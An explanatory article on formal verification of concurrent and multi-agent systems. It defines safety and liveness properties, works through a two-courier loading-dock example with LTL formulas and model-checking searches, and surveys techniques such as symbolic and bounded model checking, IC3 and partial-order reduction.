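# Safety and liveness properties in verifying concurrent and multi-agent systems

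## What does it mean to verify a system of several agents?

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system meets its specification. Engineers apply it to microchips, communication protocols and spacecraft software, and especially to concurrent systems, in which several components run at the same time and affect one another. A multi-agent system is a concurrent system whose components are agents, such as robots or programs that choose their own actions. Much of the work concerns safety and liveness properties. A safety property rules something out, such as two trains being on the same stretch of track at once. A liveness property requires that something eventually happen, for example that every train waiting at a signal gets to pass it.

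### Orderings that tests miss

Components that work correctly alone can go wrong together, because the result may depend on the order of their steps. Suppose two programs share a number x, which starts at 3. One program doubles x and the other adds 1. If the doubling comes first, x ends as 7, and if the addition comes first, x ends as 8. Neither program controls the order. Baier and Katoen's textbook *Principles of Model Checking* (2008), the source of this example, models such systems by interleaving, which means that the components take their steps one at a time and every order counts as possible behaviour. This requires no assumptions about how fast each component runs, so the model covers one processor or many.

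A slightly larger example from the same book shows how the order of steps can cause a fault. Three processes share a number x that should stay between 0 and 200. One adds 1 if x is below 200, another subtracts 1 if x is above 0, and the third sets x to 0 if x equals 200. Each looks harmless. But suppose that x is 200 and the subtracting process has just checked that x is above 0. Before it subtracts, the resetting process sets x to 0. The subtraction then leaves x at −1, because x changed after the process checked it.

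A test run exercises only one ordering of the components' steps. Two components that take ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a third component of the same length raises the count above five trillion. The operating system's scheduler usually chooses the ordering, not the tester, and a rare ordering may never occur during testing.

In May 1999 the Remote Agent, an experimental AI controller, took charge of NASA's spacecraft Deep Space 1, and within a day part of it had stopped. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, traces the fault to a gap between a check and an action. One task checked a counter, saw that no new event had arrived, and went to sleep until the next one. An event arrived between the check and the sleep, so the task missed it. The other task could not produce another event until it heard from the sleeping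 one, so each waited for the other. More than 300 hours of system-level testing on the ground had never produced this ordering. Two years earlier, the same group had used the verification tool SPIN on another part of the software and found five errors, one with exactly this pattern. Programmers wrote the code that failed in flight after that work had ended.

A stale check also started the outage of Amazon's cloud services in October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program that updates internet address records confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in force, then ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile, a second copy of the program installed a much newer plan. The delayed copy overwrote it with the old plan, which the second copy's clean-up routine then deleted as obsolete. This emptied the address record for a major database service, and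 engineers had to repair it by hand. AWS describes the interaction as unlikely, but a large service runs long enough for unlikely orderings to occur.

### States, steps and runs

Describing all possible orderings at once, instead of trying them one by one, requires a model. For example, two couriers, A and B, share a loading dock. Each courier is idle, waiting or docked, and both start idle. An idle courier may start waiting, a waiting courier may enter the dock only if the other is not docked, and a docked courier may leave and become idle again.

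A state is a complete description of the system at one moment. Here it is a pair, with A's situation first and B's second, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 combinations.

| State (A, B) | Shortest way there from (idle, idle) |
|---|---|
| (idle, idle) | the starting state |
| (waiting, idle) | A starts waiting |
| (idle, waiting) | B starts waiting |
| (waiting, waiting) | A starts waiting, B starts waiting |
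| (docked, idle) | A starts waiting, A enters |
| (idle, docked) | B starts waiting, B enters |
| (docked, waiting) | A starts waiting, A enters, B starts waiting |
| (waiting, docked) | B starts waiting, B enters, A starts waiting |
| (docked, docked) | none |

Eight of the nine states are reachable. The system could reach the ninth, (docked, docked), only if one courier entered while the other was docked, and the entry rule forbids this. Baier and Katoen analyze the same structure with two programs and a lock instead of two couriers and a dock, and they also find eight reachable states.

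The states, the possible steps between them and the initial states together make up a transition system. The textbook definition adds a set of basic facts, such as "A is docked", and a labelling that shows which of these facts are true in each state. The couriers' transition system has fourteen steps between its eight reachable states. Often more than one step is possible from the same state. From (waiting, waiting), either courier may enter, and the model does not specify which one does or how likely each is. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism, and the model uses it to represent interleaving.

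A run is an infinite sequence of states that starts in an initial state and in which each step from one state to the next is possible. In one run of the couriers, the states (idle, idle), (waiting, idle), (docked, idle) repeat in that order forever. The description allows this run even though B always stays idle. A prefix is a finite beginning of a run. For systems that can halt, a common convention lets the last state repeat forever, so that every run is still infinite.

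### What makes a component an agent

There is no agreed definition of an agent. Jamroga and Penczek, in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, treat the multi-agent system as mainly a metaphor, a way of looking at a system and talking about it. The two features that matter most for verification are that an agent chooses its own steps and that it may see only part of the state.

*Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) models each agent with a set of local states, one of them initial, and a "repertoire of choices" that lists which events are open to it in each local state. A state of the whole system combines the agents' local states. Events private to one agent interleave with other agents' events, while a shared event happens only when all the agents that share it take part together. An agent's options depend only on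 its local state, so they are the same in any two system states that differ only in the other agents' local states.

Jamroga and Penczek illustrate the partial view with two robots that push a carriage from opposite sides around a track with three positions, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Robot 1 perceives only the colour of the floor, so it cannot tell position 0 from position 2. Robot 2 perceives only the texture, so it cannot tell position 0 from position 1. When the carriage is at position 0, neither robot knows the carriage's position, although they could work it out by sharing what they perceive. The couriers also have a partial view, but it limits them less. To follow the entry rule, A must be able to tell whether B is docked, but it doesn't need to know whether B is idle or waiting.

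A plain transition system does not record why a step happened. If A enters from (waiting, waiting), B may have given way or may just have been slow. The difference is irrelevant to many requirements, but it matters when we ask what an agent could have brought about, which requires a richer logic.

### Requirements as formulas

Pnueli (1977) brought temporal logic, until then mostly a subject for philosophers, into the study of programs. Pnueli argued that the prevailing notions of correctness reduce to invariance, where a condition holds throughout the execution, and eventuality, where one thing eventually leads to another. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express both. An LTL formula is true or false of a single run, and it combines ordinary statements about states with four operators. Suppose the robots' carriage cycles forever through positions 0, 1 and 2, in that order.

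- **X** ("next"): X p is true if p holds in the next state. At the start, X(position 1) is true.
- **F** ("eventually"): F p is true if p holds now or in some later state. F(position 2) is true, since the carriage gets there after two steps.
- **G** ("always"): G p is true if p holds now and in every later state. G(not both position 0 and position 1) is true, since the carriage is never in two places.
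- **U** ("until"): p U q is true if q holds now or later and p holds in every state before that. At the start, (position 0) U (position 1) is true.

The operators can be combined. GF(position 2) means that at every moment the carriage is at position 2 or will be there later, so it visits position 2 infinitely often. FG(position 0) means that from some moment on the carriage stays at position 0 forever, which is false of this run. A system satisfies a formula if all its runs satisfy it.

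Three requirements on the couriers will serve as test cases. In the formulas, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".

| Requirement | In words | In LTL |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | The couriers are never both docked. | G ¬(docked(A) ∧ docked(B)) |
| Service | Whoever waits eventually docks. | G(waiting(A) → F docked(A)), and the same for B |
| Delivery | Once courier A is paid, the parcel is eventually delivered. | G(paid(A) → F delivered) |

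Exclusion is not enough by itself. *Going Beyond Assertions*, a course text from Brown University, points out that a protocol that never let anyone in would satisfy it. The service requirement is therefore also needed, and its outer G is essential because F docked(A) alone would be satisfied by a single docking, even if A later waited forever to dock again.

The delivery requirement has the same form as the service requirement, but the nine-state model is not enough to check it because its states contain nothing about money or parcels. Checking it would require adding two facts to every state, whether A has received payment and whether the parcel has arrived, which gives up to 36 combinations. The model would also need steps that change these facts. The formula also omits A's promise to deliver the parcel, which a customer would care about, and it would be true even if B happened to deliver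 it.

### What a model checker takes in and gives back

A model checker is a program that takes a model, usually written in a special-purpose language, and a property, often an LTL formula, and systematically explores the model's states to check whether the property holds. If the property fails, the checker returns a counterexample, which is a run of the model, or a prefix of one, that shows the failure step by step. SPIN's users can replay this trace in a simulator. The great advantage over testing is that the exploration covers an ordering that would occur once in a million executions as thoroughly as the most common one. Users still have to interpret a counterexample, and Baier and Katoen distinguish a mistake in the design from a mistake in the model and from a formula that does not capture what its writer meant.

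The checker can also run out of memory, because the number of states tends to multiply with every added component. *Token Coherence* (2026) describes a protocol that keeps language-model agents synchronized when they work on a shared artifact. Its model, with three agents and one artifact, has about 2,400 states. That is tiny compared with the 100 million to a billion states that Baier and Katoen said in 2008 could be handled by checkers that store states one by one. But the count grows combinatorially with the number of agents, and *Token Coherence* explicitly does not claim to have verified the protocol for ten.

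A model checker's results apply directly only to the model. For the 1997 study of the Remote Agent, Havelund and colleagues reduced about 3,000 lines of program to a 500-line model. This took about twelve person-weeks, while the verification took about one week, with individual searches typically lasting between half a second and 20 seconds. They made most of the simplifications informally and acknowledge that these may have removed some of the program's errors. Every error they found in the model was also in the program. An engineer can check whether a counterexample occurs in the real system, but a clean report can't be checked this way, so how far to trust it depends on what the modeller left out.

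The couriers' model is simplified in this way because it treats checking the dock and entering it as one indivisible step. Real couriers look first and then drive in. If the model separates these steps, A and B can both see an empty dock and then both enter, which puts the system in the ninth state.

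## What separates a safety property from a liveness property?

If both couriers enter the dock, the run violates the exclusion requirement at that moment, and nothing later can undo the violation. If courier A waits forever, the run violates the service requirement, but at no particular moment, because A could still dock on the next step however long it has waited. Exclusion is a safety property, and service is a liveness property. Computer scientists used these two terms for eight years before both had exact definitions.

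### From Petri nets to formal definitions

In 1967 Robert Floyd published a way to prove partial correctness and termination for a program that runs alone. Partial correctness means that if the program stops, its result is right, and termination means that it does stop. Most concurrent algorithms should never stop, so Leslie Lamport looked for broader notions, as he recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024). He published them in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977). Partial correctness became one example of a safety property, and termination one example of a liveness property.

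Lamport took both words from the theory of Petri nets, which are diagrams of concurrent processes in which tokens move from place to place. A Petri net is safe if no place ever holds more than one token, which is a safety property. But a Petri net is live if each of its transitions could still occur at some later time, whatever has happened so far. Because this concerns what remains possible rather than what will happen, Lamport warns in his note on the 1977 paper that "liveness of a Petri net is not a liveness property". In the courier example, B could still get to the dock from each of the eight reachable states, yet A may dock over and over while B waits forever. In the 1977 paper, Lamport criticizes a similarly weak notion in work by Robert Keller. Lamport concedes that it is often good enough in practice, but an unforeseen timing pattern might keep a process waiting much longer than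 seemed likely.

Lamport defined safety formally in 1984. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the first formal definition of liveness and a somewhat more general definition of safety, which does not require Lamport's assumption that repeating a state never affects whether a run has a property.

### The two definitions

Both definitions treat a property as the set of runs that meet a requirement. Any infinite sequence of states counts as a run here, even one the system could never produce. In the formulas, σ and β stand for infinite sequences of states and α for a finite one. σᵢ means the first i states of σ, and writing two sequences side by side means that the second follows the first. The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", and ∈ means "is in".

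P is a safety property if

∀σ (σ ∉ P → ∃i ∀β (σᵢβ ∉ P)).

P is a safety property if every run σ that is not in P has a finite prefix such that every run starting with that prefix is also not in P. Katoen (2007), in the lecture *Safety and Liveness Properties*, calls this a bad prefix. For the exclusion requirement, every prefix that contains the state (docked, docked) is bad.

P is a liveness property if

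∀α ∃β (αβ ∈ P).

P is a liveness property if, for every finite sequence α, there is an infinite sequence β such that α followed by β is in P. This means that P has no bad prefixes. Alpern and Schneider connect this idea to a line from Cicero, "While there's life there's hope." The service requirement is a liveness property because, after any prefix, A could dock, then B, and then both could stay idle forever, which leaves no wait unanswered.

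The continuation β may depend on α. Alpern and Schneider considered a stricter definition, under which the same continuation must work after every prefix. This would exclude requirements such as "if the carriage starts at position 0, it eventually stays there for good, and otherwise it eventually stays away from there for good". Every prefix has a suitable continuation, but no single continuation works both for prefixes that start at 0 and for those that start elsewhere. An even stricter definition would require that adding any prefix to the start of a run with the property produces another run with the property. The service requirement would not qualify, because a run in which both couriers are always idle satisfies it, but if we add a state in which A is waiting to the start of that run, A's wait never ends.

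Alpern and Schneider argue that the definition of liveness could not be looser. If some prefix had no continuation in P, reaching that prefix would itself be a bad thing, so P would be at least partly a safety property. They had no proof that every stricter definition is wrong, and thought it naive to expect one, because "good thing" and "bad thing" are not well-defined concepts.

A bad thing must happen at an identifiable point in a run, but a good thing need not. If a bad thing took an entire infinite run to happen, as when A waits forever, A could still escape it at every moment, and forbidding it would amount to requiring that A eventually dock, which is a liveness property. A good thing can be a single event, such as A's first docking in F docked(A), or an endless series of events, as in GF docked(A), which requires A to dock infinitely often. A finite prefix can therefore show that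 a run satisfies F docked(A), but no finite prefix can show that a run satisfies GF docked(A).

Only the set of all runs is both a safety property and a liveness property, because a liveness property has no bad prefixes, and no run can violate a safety property that has no bad prefixes.

### Why every property splits into the two

Some requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. Suppose A has joined the line and must stay in it until it docks, written waiting(A) U docked(A) in LTL. A run can violate this at a definite moment, if A leaves the line before docking, or without any such moment, if A waits forever. The requirement is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be expressed this way.

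The proof starts from the smallest safety property that contains P. This property, the closure of P, is written C(P) and consists of all runs whose every prefix can be extended to a run in P. The argument below is by cases and follows Lamport's *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (2025), whereas Alpern and Schneider argue by contradiction.

1. **C(P) contains P.** If a run is in P, each of its prefixes has a continuation in P, namely the rest of that run.
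2. **C(P) is a safety property.** If a run is not in C(P), one of its prefixes has no continuation in P. Any other run that starts with this prefix is outside C(P) for the same reason, so the prefix is bad.
3. **No smaller safety property contains P.** Let Q be a safety property that contains P, and suppose that some run in C(P) were missing from Q. Then a prefix of that run would have no continuation in Q, and therefore none in P. But every prefix of a run in C(P) has a continuation in P.
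4. **Define the liveness part.** Let L contain every run except those that are in C(P) but not in P. A run is then in L if it is in P or outside C(P).
5. **C(P) and L intersect in P.** A run in both is in C(P), so it can be in L only by being in P. Conversely, every run in P is in both.
6. **L is a liveness property.** Take any prefix. If it has a continuation in P, the resulting run is in L, because L contains P. If it has none, every run that starts with it is outside C(P) and so is also in L. Either way, the prefix has a continuation in L.

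In an example of this construction adapted from Lamport, P requires a number x to start at 0 and rise by 1 at each step until it stops changing for good. The closure of P adds exactly one run, in which x rises by 1 forever, because every finite prefix of that run can be continued so that x eventually stops. L is then the set of all runs except that one.

For waiting(A) U docked(A), the closure adds the runs in which A waits forever. The safety part is thus "A does not stop waiting before it docks", and the liveness part is "A does not wait forever". For "p until q", Alpern and Schneider instead use "q eventually happens" as the liveness part. Both splits are correct. Katoen presents a result showing that C(P) is always the strongest possible safety part and L the weakest possible liveness part. Here L requires only that A eventually stop waiting, and the safety part ensures that A stops by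 docking.

Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck classified "p until q" as liveness in 1985. Alpern and Schneider objected in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (1986) that p failing before q holds is a bad thing, so the formula has an element of safety. Their definitions also have the advantage of not depending on notation or particular proof rules.

### Closed sets, dense sets and a second theorem

The theorem can also be seen geometrically, a view Alpern and Schneider credit to Gordon Plotkin. In this view, two runs are close together if they agree for a long time before they differ. Lamport suggests a distance of 1/(n + 1) for runs that agree on exactly their first n states, so runs that first differ in their tenth state are 1/10 apart.

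A set of runs is closed if it contains every run that its members come arbitrarily close to. The property "A eventually docks" is not closed. Runs in which A waits 10 steps, 100 steps, 1,000 steps and so on before docking all satisfy it, but they come ever closer to the run in which A waits forever, which does not. Safety properties are exactly the closed sets, so if every finite beginning of a run can be continued to a run in a safety property, the original run is in the property too.

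A set of runs is dense if it has members arbitrarily close to every run, just as there are finite decimals arbitrarily close to every number. Liveness properties are exactly the dense sets, because every finite prefix of a run is also the start of some run in a liveness property. In these terms, the theorem is that every set of runs is the intersection of a closed set and a dense set.

Alpern and Schneider also proved the less well-known result that, if a system has at least two states, every property P is the intersection of two *liveness* properties. For two distinct states a and b, let L₁ contain all runs in P and all runs that end by repeating a forever, and let L₂ contain all runs in P and all runs that end by repeating b forever. Both are liveness properties because any finite prefix can be extended by repeating a forever or b forever. No run ends in both ways, so only the runs in P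 are in both sets.

The theorem gives two odd requirements when applied to exclusion with (idle, idle) as a and (docked, idle) as b: "the couriers are never both docked, or eventually both stay idle forever", and "the couriers are never both docked, or eventually A stays docked and B stays idle forever". Neither has a bad prefix, because even after a collision the couriers could still enter the required state and stay there. Together they are equivalent to exclusion, which a single collision permanently violates.

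Combining safety properties always gives another safety property, but combining liveness properties can rule out some prefixes or even every run. For example, "A is eventually idle forever" and "A is eventually docked forever" are both liveness properties, and no run satisfies both. Plotkin disliked the definition of liveness for this reason. The objection has some force, since it means that one cannot classify a specification by classifying its items one at a time. The safety–liveness split is still useful because it separates what a prefix can violate from what no prefix can. Splitting exclusion into two liveness properties does not make this separation, because each property still contains the whole of exclusion.

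### Cases that are easy to misclassify

A requirement is a safety property exactly when every violation of it has a bad prefix. Whether it sounds like a prohibition or a demand for progress is an unreliable guide.

| Requirement | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock never occurs. | Safety | A prefix is bad once it reaches a state in which no agent can move. |
| First come, first served. | Safety | A prefix is bad once someone is served before an earlier arrival. |
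| Every request gets a reply within k steps. | Safety | A prefix is bad once k steps have passed after a request without a reply. |
| No agent starves. | Liveness | However long an agent has waited, its turn can still come. |
| The program terminates. | Liveness | However long the program has run, it can still stop. |

Deadlock freedom causes confusion because people also use the phrase for something stronger. Lamport's 1977 paper studies a producer that puts messages into a buffer and a consumer that takes them out. Its proof that they cannot deadlock is in the part on liveness and shows that the number of messages sent and received grows without limit, which is a claim about progress. In the narrower sense used in the table, deadlock freedom concerns single states. Sistla (1994), in *Safety, Liveness and Fairness in Temporal Logic*, writes it as G(no-deadlock), an invariant, which means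 a condition that must hold in every reachable state. A system can satisfy this invariant even if its agents keep moving without making progress.

First come, first served is a safety property but not an invariant of the couriers' model. The state (waiting, waiting) does not record who arrived first, so that state alone does not determine whether B may enter, although the prefix that led to it does. The usual remedy is to add the missing history to the state, for example by recording who has waited longer. Lamport points out that extra variables can turn any safety property into an invariant in this way. In the 1977 paper, he used a different method for his bakery algorithm, in which processes take numbers like customers in a shop. He removed the step by which the earlier process leaves the protected section and proved that the later process then never gets in.

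"A reply within k steps" probably misleads more people than any other case. It demands action, and it is stronger than the liveness property "a reply eventually". Yet a prefix can violate it, so it is a safety property. Katoen slips "the program terminates within 31 computational steps" into a list of liveness examples to make the point. For k = 2, Sistla uses a formula of this form:

G(request → (reply ∨ X reply ∨ X X reply)),

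where ∨ means "or". Counting steps has a drawback, because the number depends on how finely the model divides time. If one action becomes two in a more detailed model, a reply that used to arrive in time may now be late. Deadlines measured by a clock in the state avoid this problem, and they are safety properties too.

Lamport wrote in 1977 that designers of real programs want a result within a reasonable time, not just eventually. In the 2025 book, he calls liveness useless in theory, since a program that terminates after a billion years satisfies it, but useful in practice. Proving that a program terminates at all is easier than proving that it terminates in time, and a program that never terminates certainly misses any deadline. The proof also requires understanding what the program must do to finish, which helps in judging how long it will take. This defence is sensible, but it makes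 liveness a substitute for the time limit people actually want, which a proof of liveness alone doesn't provide.

Sometimes the form of an LTL formula reveals its class. Sistla proved that a formula expresses a safety property if it uses only "and", "or", X, G and "unless", and if "not" applies only to statements about single states. "Unless" is like "until", except that the awaited event need not come. So "no allocation unless a request has come first" is a safety property. The deadline formula also has this form, because "request → …" is short for "not request, or …". A formula without this form can still express a safety property. For example, ¬F docked(A) uses F, but it means the same as G ¬docked(A), which is a safety property.

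Deciding the question for an arbitrary formula is much harder. Sistla showed that recognizing safety formulas is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input. It is this hard because an easy test for safety would also give an easy test for whether a formula f is true of every run. Take a fact Q that f does not mention and form "f, or eventually Q". If f is true of every run, so is the combination, so it is trivially a safety property. If f fails on some run, the combination fails on that run when Q never holds. But any prefix of that run could be continued so that Q holds, so the combination is not a safety property. Sistla's test for liveness is even slower, taking time doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

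"Safety" here has a different meaning than in "AI safety", which concerns harm from AI systems. Serving requests out of order may hurt nobody, but a system that allows it violates a safety property if first come, first served is required. People may die if an emergency line never answers, yet the property violated is liveness. Lamport notes that a system that does nothing satisfies most safety properties. This is one reason to check liveness as well, since a mistake in a model can disable the steps that would have exposed a fault. Deadlines are an exception among safety properties, because a system that does nothing misses the deadline for any request it receives.

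### Two kinds of proof

The distinction has lasted largely because the two kinds of property need different proofs. A safety proof uses an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start, that every possible step preserves, and that implies the requirement. In the couriers' original model, exclusion itself is an invariant. Both couriers start idle, and the entry rule blocks every step that would put both in the dock. The proof does not depend on how long a run is or what the couriers will eventually do.

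A preserved condition alone cannot show that something will happen, because a system that never changes state preserves every condition that holds. A liveness proof also needs a ranking, a quantity that keeps falling until the good thing happens and that cannot fall forever. An ordering without endless descents is called well-founded, and the natural numbers are the standard example. In one of the 1977 paper's examples, a program starts with a positive whole number n, which serves as the ranking, and repeatedly subtracts 1 until it reaches 0 and stops. Every run terminates, so the liveness property "the program terminates" holds. No fixed number of steps is enough for all starting values, so the safety property "the program terminates within k steps" fails for every k.

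Until 1986, only practical experience supported this match between properties and proofs. Alpern and Schneider explained it with Büchi automata, which are finite diagrams of nodes and arrows that read a run one state at a time. Some nodes are marked as accepting, and the automaton accepts a run if it passes through accepting nodes infinitely often. It rejects a run if it gets stuck because no arrow fits the next state, or if it ends up circling forever among nodes that are not accepting.

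In an automaton for a safety property, every loop contains an accepting node, so the automaton can reject a run only by getting stuck. An invariance argument is enough to prove that it never gets stuck on any of the system's runs, and therefore that the system has the property. In an automaton for a liveness property, every node has an arrow for each possible state and a path to an accepting node, so the automaton can reject a run only by looping forever without reaching an accepting node again. Ruling this out requires a ranking that decreases until the automaton reaches an accepting node. The proof also needs invariants, as a safety proof does, to connect the system's state with the automaton's position.

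The paper covers properties that deterministic Büchi automata can specify, meaning automata that never have a choice of which arrow to follow. It also gives a mechanical way to extract the safety part of such a property, by deleting every node that cannot reach an accepting node and marking the rest as accepting. Manolios and Trefler have since extended the classification to branching time, where a property concerns whole trees of possible futures.

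No ranking can prove the service requirement for the couriers without a further assumption, since A may keep docking while B waits. This assumption, called fairness, is that the system does not pass over B forever. Exclusion doesn't need it, because fairness only rules out runs in which something possible never happens, and no prefix can show that it never will.

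## How is a safety property checked?

To check exclusion, a model checker determines whether the couriers can reach the state (docked, docked). It can check any invariant this way, because a run violates an invariant exactly when it reaches a state where the invariant's condition fails. The checker explores from the initial states until it finds such a state or runs out of new ones.

### Searching for a bad state

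The standard method is breadth-first search:

```
queue   := all initial states
visited := all initial states
while queue is not empty:
    s := remove the oldest state from queue
    if s is bad: return the path that led to s
    for each state t that is one step from s:
        if t is not in visited:
            add t to visited and to the end of queue
            record that t was reached from s
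return "no violation"
```

Each state enters the queue at most once, so the search of a finite model always ends. The oldest state leaves the queue first, so the search handles states in order of how many steps they are from the start. When it finds a bad state, no other bad state is closer to the start, and the recorded steps give a shortest counterexample, which is usually easier to understand than a longer one. Depth-first search, which follows one path as far as possible before backing up, would also find a bad state, but perhaps by a much longer path.

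In the couriers' original model, the search proceeds as follows.

| Steps from the start | New states |
|---|---|
| 0 | (idle, idle) |
| 1 | (waiting, idle), (idle, waiting) |
| 2 | (docked, idle), (waiting, waiting), (idle, docked) |
| 3 | (docked, waiting), (waiting, docked) |

From each of the last two states, the only possible step is for the docked courier to leave, which leads to a state already visited. The search ends after visiting eight states and finding no violation. This proves exclusion for runs of any length, because the eight states include the initial state, no step leads out of them, and none of them is bad.

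### When looking and entering are separate steps

Suppose now that a waiting courier first looks at the dock and becomes "cleared" if the other courier is not docked. A cleared courier may then enter at any time without looking again. Each courier now has four possible situations, which makes 16 combinations. The search reaches all of them, and the last one it finds is (docked, docked):

1. A starts waiting: (waiting, idle).
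2. B starts waiting: (waiting, waiting).
3. A looks and sees an empty dock: (cleared, waiting).
4. B looks and sees an empty dock: (cleared, cleared).
5. A enters: (docked, cleared).
6. B enters: (docked, docked).

A collision takes at least six steps, since each courier needs three to get from idle to docked. There are 20 ways to interleave A's three steps with B's, and 12 of them end in a collision. In the other eight, one courier would not look until the other had docked, so it would not become cleared. The collisions come from the same kind of gap between check and action as in the Remote Agent.

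One repair is to have a courier look at the dock and reserve it in a single step. A courier then becomes cleared only if the other is neither cleared nor docked. The search of the repaired model visits 12 states and finds no violation.

### Observers for properties that are not invariants

"First come, first served" depends on history that the couriers' states do not record, but an observer automaton can track it. The observer reads the run one state at a time without influencing it, and moves to an error node when the states read so far form a bad prefix.

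An observer with six nodes is enough for the couriers' original model: nobody waits, only A waits, only B waits, both wait and A came first, both wait and B came first, and error. The observer moves to the error node if both wait and A came first but B docks, or if both wait and B came first but A docks. The model checker then searches the product of the system and the observer, whose states are pairs of a system state and an observer node. The system serves couriers in order of arrival exactly when "the observer is never in the error node" is an invariant of the product.

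The original entry rule fails this check when A starts waiting, then B starts waiting, then B enters. If the rule admits only whoever arrived first, the search visits nine pairs and finds no violation. The nine pairs are the eight original states, with (waiting, waiting) counted twice, once for each order of arrival.

General-purpose LTL checkers search for a loop that violates the formula, because liveness properties require it. Kupferman and Vardi, in *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (2001), studied how large an observer must be to replace this with the simpler search for a bad prefix. What they call a tight observer, one that accepts every bad prefix, can be doubly exponential in the length of the LTL formula. Even if the property is already given as a Büchi automaton with n nodes, a tight observer may need exponentially many nodes in n.

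An example adapted from theirs shows why. A courier visits some of n docks, a bell rings, and the next dock visited must be a new one. If the courier has already visited all n docks, the prefix is bad as soon as the bell rings, because no new dock is left. To recognize this immediately, an observer must keep track of which docks the courier has visited, and there are 2ⁿ possible sets. But if the observer may wait one more step, it only has to detect a return to an old dock. A nondeterministic automaton, which accepts if any of its choices leads to acceptance, can do this with a number of nodes proportional to n. It picks one visited dock and checks whether the courier goes there right after the bell.

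Kupferman and Vardi call an observer fine if it accepts at least one bad prefix of every violating run. This is enough for verification, although the counterexample may be slightly longer than necessary. They showed that for most formulas people are likely to write, a small change to the ordinary automaton for violating runs gives a fine observer of the same size. The exceptions are formulas they call pathologically safe, whose wording hides the fact that they express safety properties. Suppose that exactly one courier is on duty at any time, and consider this requirement:

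(G duty(A) ∨ FG duty(B)) ∧ (G duty(B) ∨ FG duty(A)).

If the couriers ever change shifts, neither has always been on duty, so A and B must each eventually take over for good. They cannot both do so, so the first change of shift is already a violation. But an observer that checks the formula piece by piece would not report it then, because either courier could still take over for good. If a search with this observer finds no violation, that proves the property holds only if the formula is not pathologically safe, which a separate test can establish.

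Kupferman and Lampert, in *On the Construction of Fine Automata for Safety Properties* (2006), did come across formulas in practice for which the more efficient construction fails. They proved that every safety formula in LTL has a fine observer of only singly exponential size, which is also the worst-case size of the ordinary automaton. Their observer counts how often the automaton for violating runs passes through an accepting node. Suppose that after many such visits the prefix could still be extended to a satisfying run. An automaton for satisfying runs could then follow the same prefix, and the two automata would be in the same pair of nodes at two of the visits. Repeating the part of the prefix between those two visits forever would give a run that both violates and satisfies the formula, which is impossible, so the prefix must be bad once the count passes a fixed limit.

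### State explosion

If n agents have k local states each, the system has up to kⁿ states. Each courier in the look-then-enter model has four possible situations, so two couriers give 16 combinations, ten give about a million and twenty give about 1.1 trillion. Recording the situations of twenty couriers takes at least five bytes per state, so the visited set could take up 5.5 terabytes. Each additional yes-or-no variable can also double the number of states.

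This growth, known as state explosion, is the main obstacle to model checking. Jamroga and Penczek cite a result that checking concurrent programs against formulas of CTL, a temporal logic that can express invariants, is PSPACE-complete in the size of the agents' separate descriptions. No method is therefore likely to be fast on every model, but many models have regularities that a checker can use.

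### Checking without listing every state

**Symbolic model checking** represents a set of states with a formula. If each state is a string of bits, the formula "the first bit is 1" describes half of all possible states, however many there are. The checker applies the step relation to the entire set at once, repeating until no new states appear. It usually stores the formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that test one bit after another and share identical parts.

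The size of a diagram can depend heavily on the order in which it tests the bits. Jamroga and Penczek give the example of the set of states in which at least one of n pairs of bits consists of two 1s. For 20 pairs, the diagram needs about 40 nodes if it tests the two bits of each pair together, but about two million if it tests the first bit of every pair before any second bit. If the search finishes without finding a violation, this proves that the property holds, just as with ordinary breadth-first search.

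**Bounded model checking** asks whether a counterexample of a given length exists. For length 6, it builds the formula

Init(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(s₅, s₆) ∧ Bad(s₆),

where s₀ to s₆ stand for unknown states. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, then searches for a solution. In the look-then-enter model there is none for lengths 0 to 5, and for length 6 every solution is a run that ends in a collision. SAT solvers can often handle formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, so this is a powerful way to find errors.

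But "no violation" covers only runs up to the bound. A check that stopped at five steps would have missed the collision. The result becomes a proof if every reachable state is known to lie within the bound. In the repaired model, no reachable state is more than four steps from the start, so checking lengths 0 to 4 is enough, but showing this takes a separate argument.

An **inductive invariant** is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. It lets us prove safety without exploring runs. In the repaired model, exclusion is true but not inductive, because the state (cleared, docked) satisfies exclusion and a single step leads to (docked, docked). The couriers can never reach (cleared, docked), but checking single steps doesn't show that. The stronger condition "at most one courier is cleared or docked" is inductive and implies exclusion.

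IC3, an algorithm that Aaron Bradley published in 2011, finds such conditions automatically. It keeps a series of conditions, where condition i holds in every state reachable within i steps and possibly in others. When a state such as (cleared, docked) satisfies the latest condition but could lead to a collision, IC3 uses a SAT solver to look for a predecessor that satisfies the previous condition. If there is none, IC3 strengthens the conditions to exclude the state and as many similar ones as it can. If there is one, IC3 checks that predecessor in the same way, and a chain that reaches back to an initial state is a counterexample. Once two neighbouring conditions are equal, they are inductive, which proves that no run of any length violates the property. Another program can check the resulting invariant independently.

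### Leaving out orders and details

**Partial-order reduction** avoids exploring every order of steps that do not affect one another. Ten idle couriers can start waiting in 3,628,800 different orders, which pass through 1,024 different states. All the orders end in the same state, and exclusion does not depend on which one the couriers take, so the checker can follow a single order, which passes through only 11 states. It could not do this for "first come, first served", because that property depends on the order of arrival.

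A result of "no violation" is again a proof, provided that the steps really are independent and the checker doesn't keep postponing some relevant step forever. The method helps most when agents rarely interact. It must still check both orders of one courier's look and the other's entry, because the order decides whether they collide.

**Abstraction** removes details from the model, so that many states become one. If the abstract model allows everything the original allows, and perhaps more, then a safety property that holds in the abstract model also holds in the original. But a counterexample may be spurious, meaning that only the abstract model allows it, so the user or the tool must try to reproduce it in the original model and, if that fails, put some of the details back.

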